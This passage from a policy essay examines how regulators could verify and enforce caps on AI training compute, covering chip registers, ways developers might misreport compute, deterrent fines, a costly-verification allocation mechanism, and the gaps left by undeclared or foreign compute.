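All the mechanisms with a shadow price assume that each developer's compute use is public knowledge. A planner enforcing a legal cap would have to find out how much each developer uses. For this, Sastry and colleagues list reports from developers and cloud providers, an international chip register, and workload monitoring that protects users' privacy. They also list physical limits on chip-to-chip connections, which would stop anyone from joining a large number of chips into one machine.

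Meters can count chips, hours and electricity, and a cloud provider knows who rented a cluster and for how long. Records can also reveal something about the type of work. Gan cites work by Heim and colleagues on how cloud providers can distinguish training a model from running one, and a 2023 proposal by Shavit to verify compliance with rules on large training runs by monitoring chips. A very large run is therefore hard to hide from a regulator that can inspect the data centre.

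Developers could also manipulate how their compute is counted. SB 27 measures compute in arithmetic operations and lets each developer choose how to count them, which Lifland and colleagues criticise. Suppose a developer has 100 chips of type X and 100 of type Y that do equally useful work, but each X chip is officially rated at two units and each Y chip at one. If the developer uses all the Y chips for research and all the X chips for other work, it can report that research uses 100 of its 300 rated units, or 33%, when the true share is half. A regulator could set one conversion rate for each type of chip, much as ACCESS does for American supercomputers.

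Checking what compute is used for is much harder than checking how much is used. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful, and the chips do the same arithmetic whatever the researchers intend. The AI Futures Project would therefore have auditors check whether a developer has published its safety research, instead of judging whether the research is really about safety. A developer that used the reserved 25% for capability research would have to publish the results, which its rivals could then copy.

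This deterrent is weaker than it looks, because a developer has to spend the 25% on published research anyway. If it chooses capability research, it gives up only the safety research it could have done with the same compute, and it may prefer a better product that rivals can copy to safety findings that rivals can also copy. The group's precautions are therefore important. It would start the minimum at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if developers spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it only if the published work proved mainly useful for safety.

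Auditors inside a company can establish more than outside records can, because they can read code, question staff and check that customers are genuine. These checks are needed because a developer could have a friendly customer generate training data and then buy it back. The AI Futures Project would ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. According to Lifland and colleagues, SB 27 has a similar gap, because a startup could do research with a large developer's models without that research counting towards the developer's limit. The limit also exempts models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so a developer might move its research to smaller models.

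Independent checks may also come late. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. But SB 27 would not require independent verification of compute figures until October 2028, 18 months after its limit took effect.

Fines must be large enough to deter developers even though auditors will miss some violations. The fine under SB 27 would be up to $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Suppose a secret run lasts 100 days, is worth $500 million to the developer and has a one-in-five chance of discovery. At $1 million a day, the expected fine is $20 million, too little to deter the developer. The fine would have to reach $2.5 billion for the expected penalty to equal the gain, so deterrence depends on the revenue percentage, which the bill leaves blank.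 The American sulphur market combined continuous meters on smokestacks with a penalty of $2,000 a ton, over ten times the usual price of a permit in the 1990s, and nearly every power station complied.

### When checking is expensive

A planner that cannot check every claim must choose which to check. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) solves a basic version of this problem. A planner has one block to award and cannot charge for it. Every developer wants the block, and only that developer knows how valuable giving it the block would be to the planner. The planner can pay to check any developer and learn this value.

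In the best mechanism, the planner picks one "favoured" developer in advance, sets a threshold, and calculates each developer's net claim by subtracting the cost of checking the claim. If no other developer's net claim reaches the threshold, the favoured developer gets the block without a check. Otherwise, the planner checks whichever developer has the highest net claim and awards it the block if the claim is true. Nobody gains by lying, because an exaggerated claim can win only if it passes a check.

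Suppose the values of A, B and C are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a check costs 0.08 and A is the favoured developer. The threshold then corresponds to a claim of 0.40. If B claims 0.35 and C claims 0.30, A gets the block unchecked, even if its own value is only 0.1. If B claims 0.70 and A claims 0.50, the planner checks B. If B's value is exactly 0.40, the planner is indifferent between giving A the block unchecked, which is worth 0.5 on average, and checking the higher of A's and B's claims, which is worth (1 + 0.4²)/2 − 0.08 = 0.5. In this example, the planner makes no check in 16% of cases.

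This approach has an advantage over an auction for frontier compute because the planner cares about the public value of a run, not what a developer would pay. But when developers are otherwise alike, the planner should favour the one with the highest checking cost. If checking A costs 0.18 instead of 0.08, B or C has to claim at least 0.50 to trigger a check, and A's chance of winning without one rises from 16% to 25%. The theory takes the cost of a check as given, but a developer could make itself harder to inspect. The planner would do better to require standard records from every developer and refuse compute to any that did not keep them.

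The theory also assumes that a check reveals the truth, but no inspector can establish what a training run will be worth before it happens. Inspectors could verify narrower claims, such as that the data is ready, that the developer has finished its safety tests, and that its last run used the compute it asked for. A planner that based awards on these facts would have less information about need, but it could rely on that information.

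### Compute outside the cap

A quota limits only the compute that the planner knows about. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. He said he had been unaware of any diversion, according to Hashim and colleagues. If a chip maker cannot trace its chips, a register of them will have gaps. Consumer chips are another possible source of unregistered compute. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A would bring them under cap-and-trade, or redesign them so that they could not train AI, if production approached twice its current level.

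Undeclared compute also causes a planner that relies on a shadow price to set that price too low. Suppose the budget per round is 0.5, and developers use exactly that much but declare only 0.3. With a step size of 0.1, the planner lowers the price by 0.02 each round because declared use is below the budget. It then approves more requests, and total use goes over the cap. Meanwhile, honest developers pay for compute that others get free by not declaring it.

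A domestic cap doesn't bind foreign developers. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. If those estimates are right, the United States could slow down for a limited time without losing its lead, but it couldn't keep a strict cap for five years unless China accepted one too. Developers would know this, so they might hold back chips and training plans until the cap ended.

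An international cap would last longer, but its members would need more than embedded auditors to verify one another's use. A government can tamper with equipment in its own data centres in ways that a company would find difficult. The AI Futures Project therefore wants hardware checks, such as devices that monitor the traffic between chips, in place before an agreement begins. It also warns that chips would pile up during a long agreement. If the agreement then collapsed, developers could use them all for capability research at once, and progress might be faster than if there had never been a cap. Plan A tries to prevent this with what the group calls "mutually assured compute destruction".
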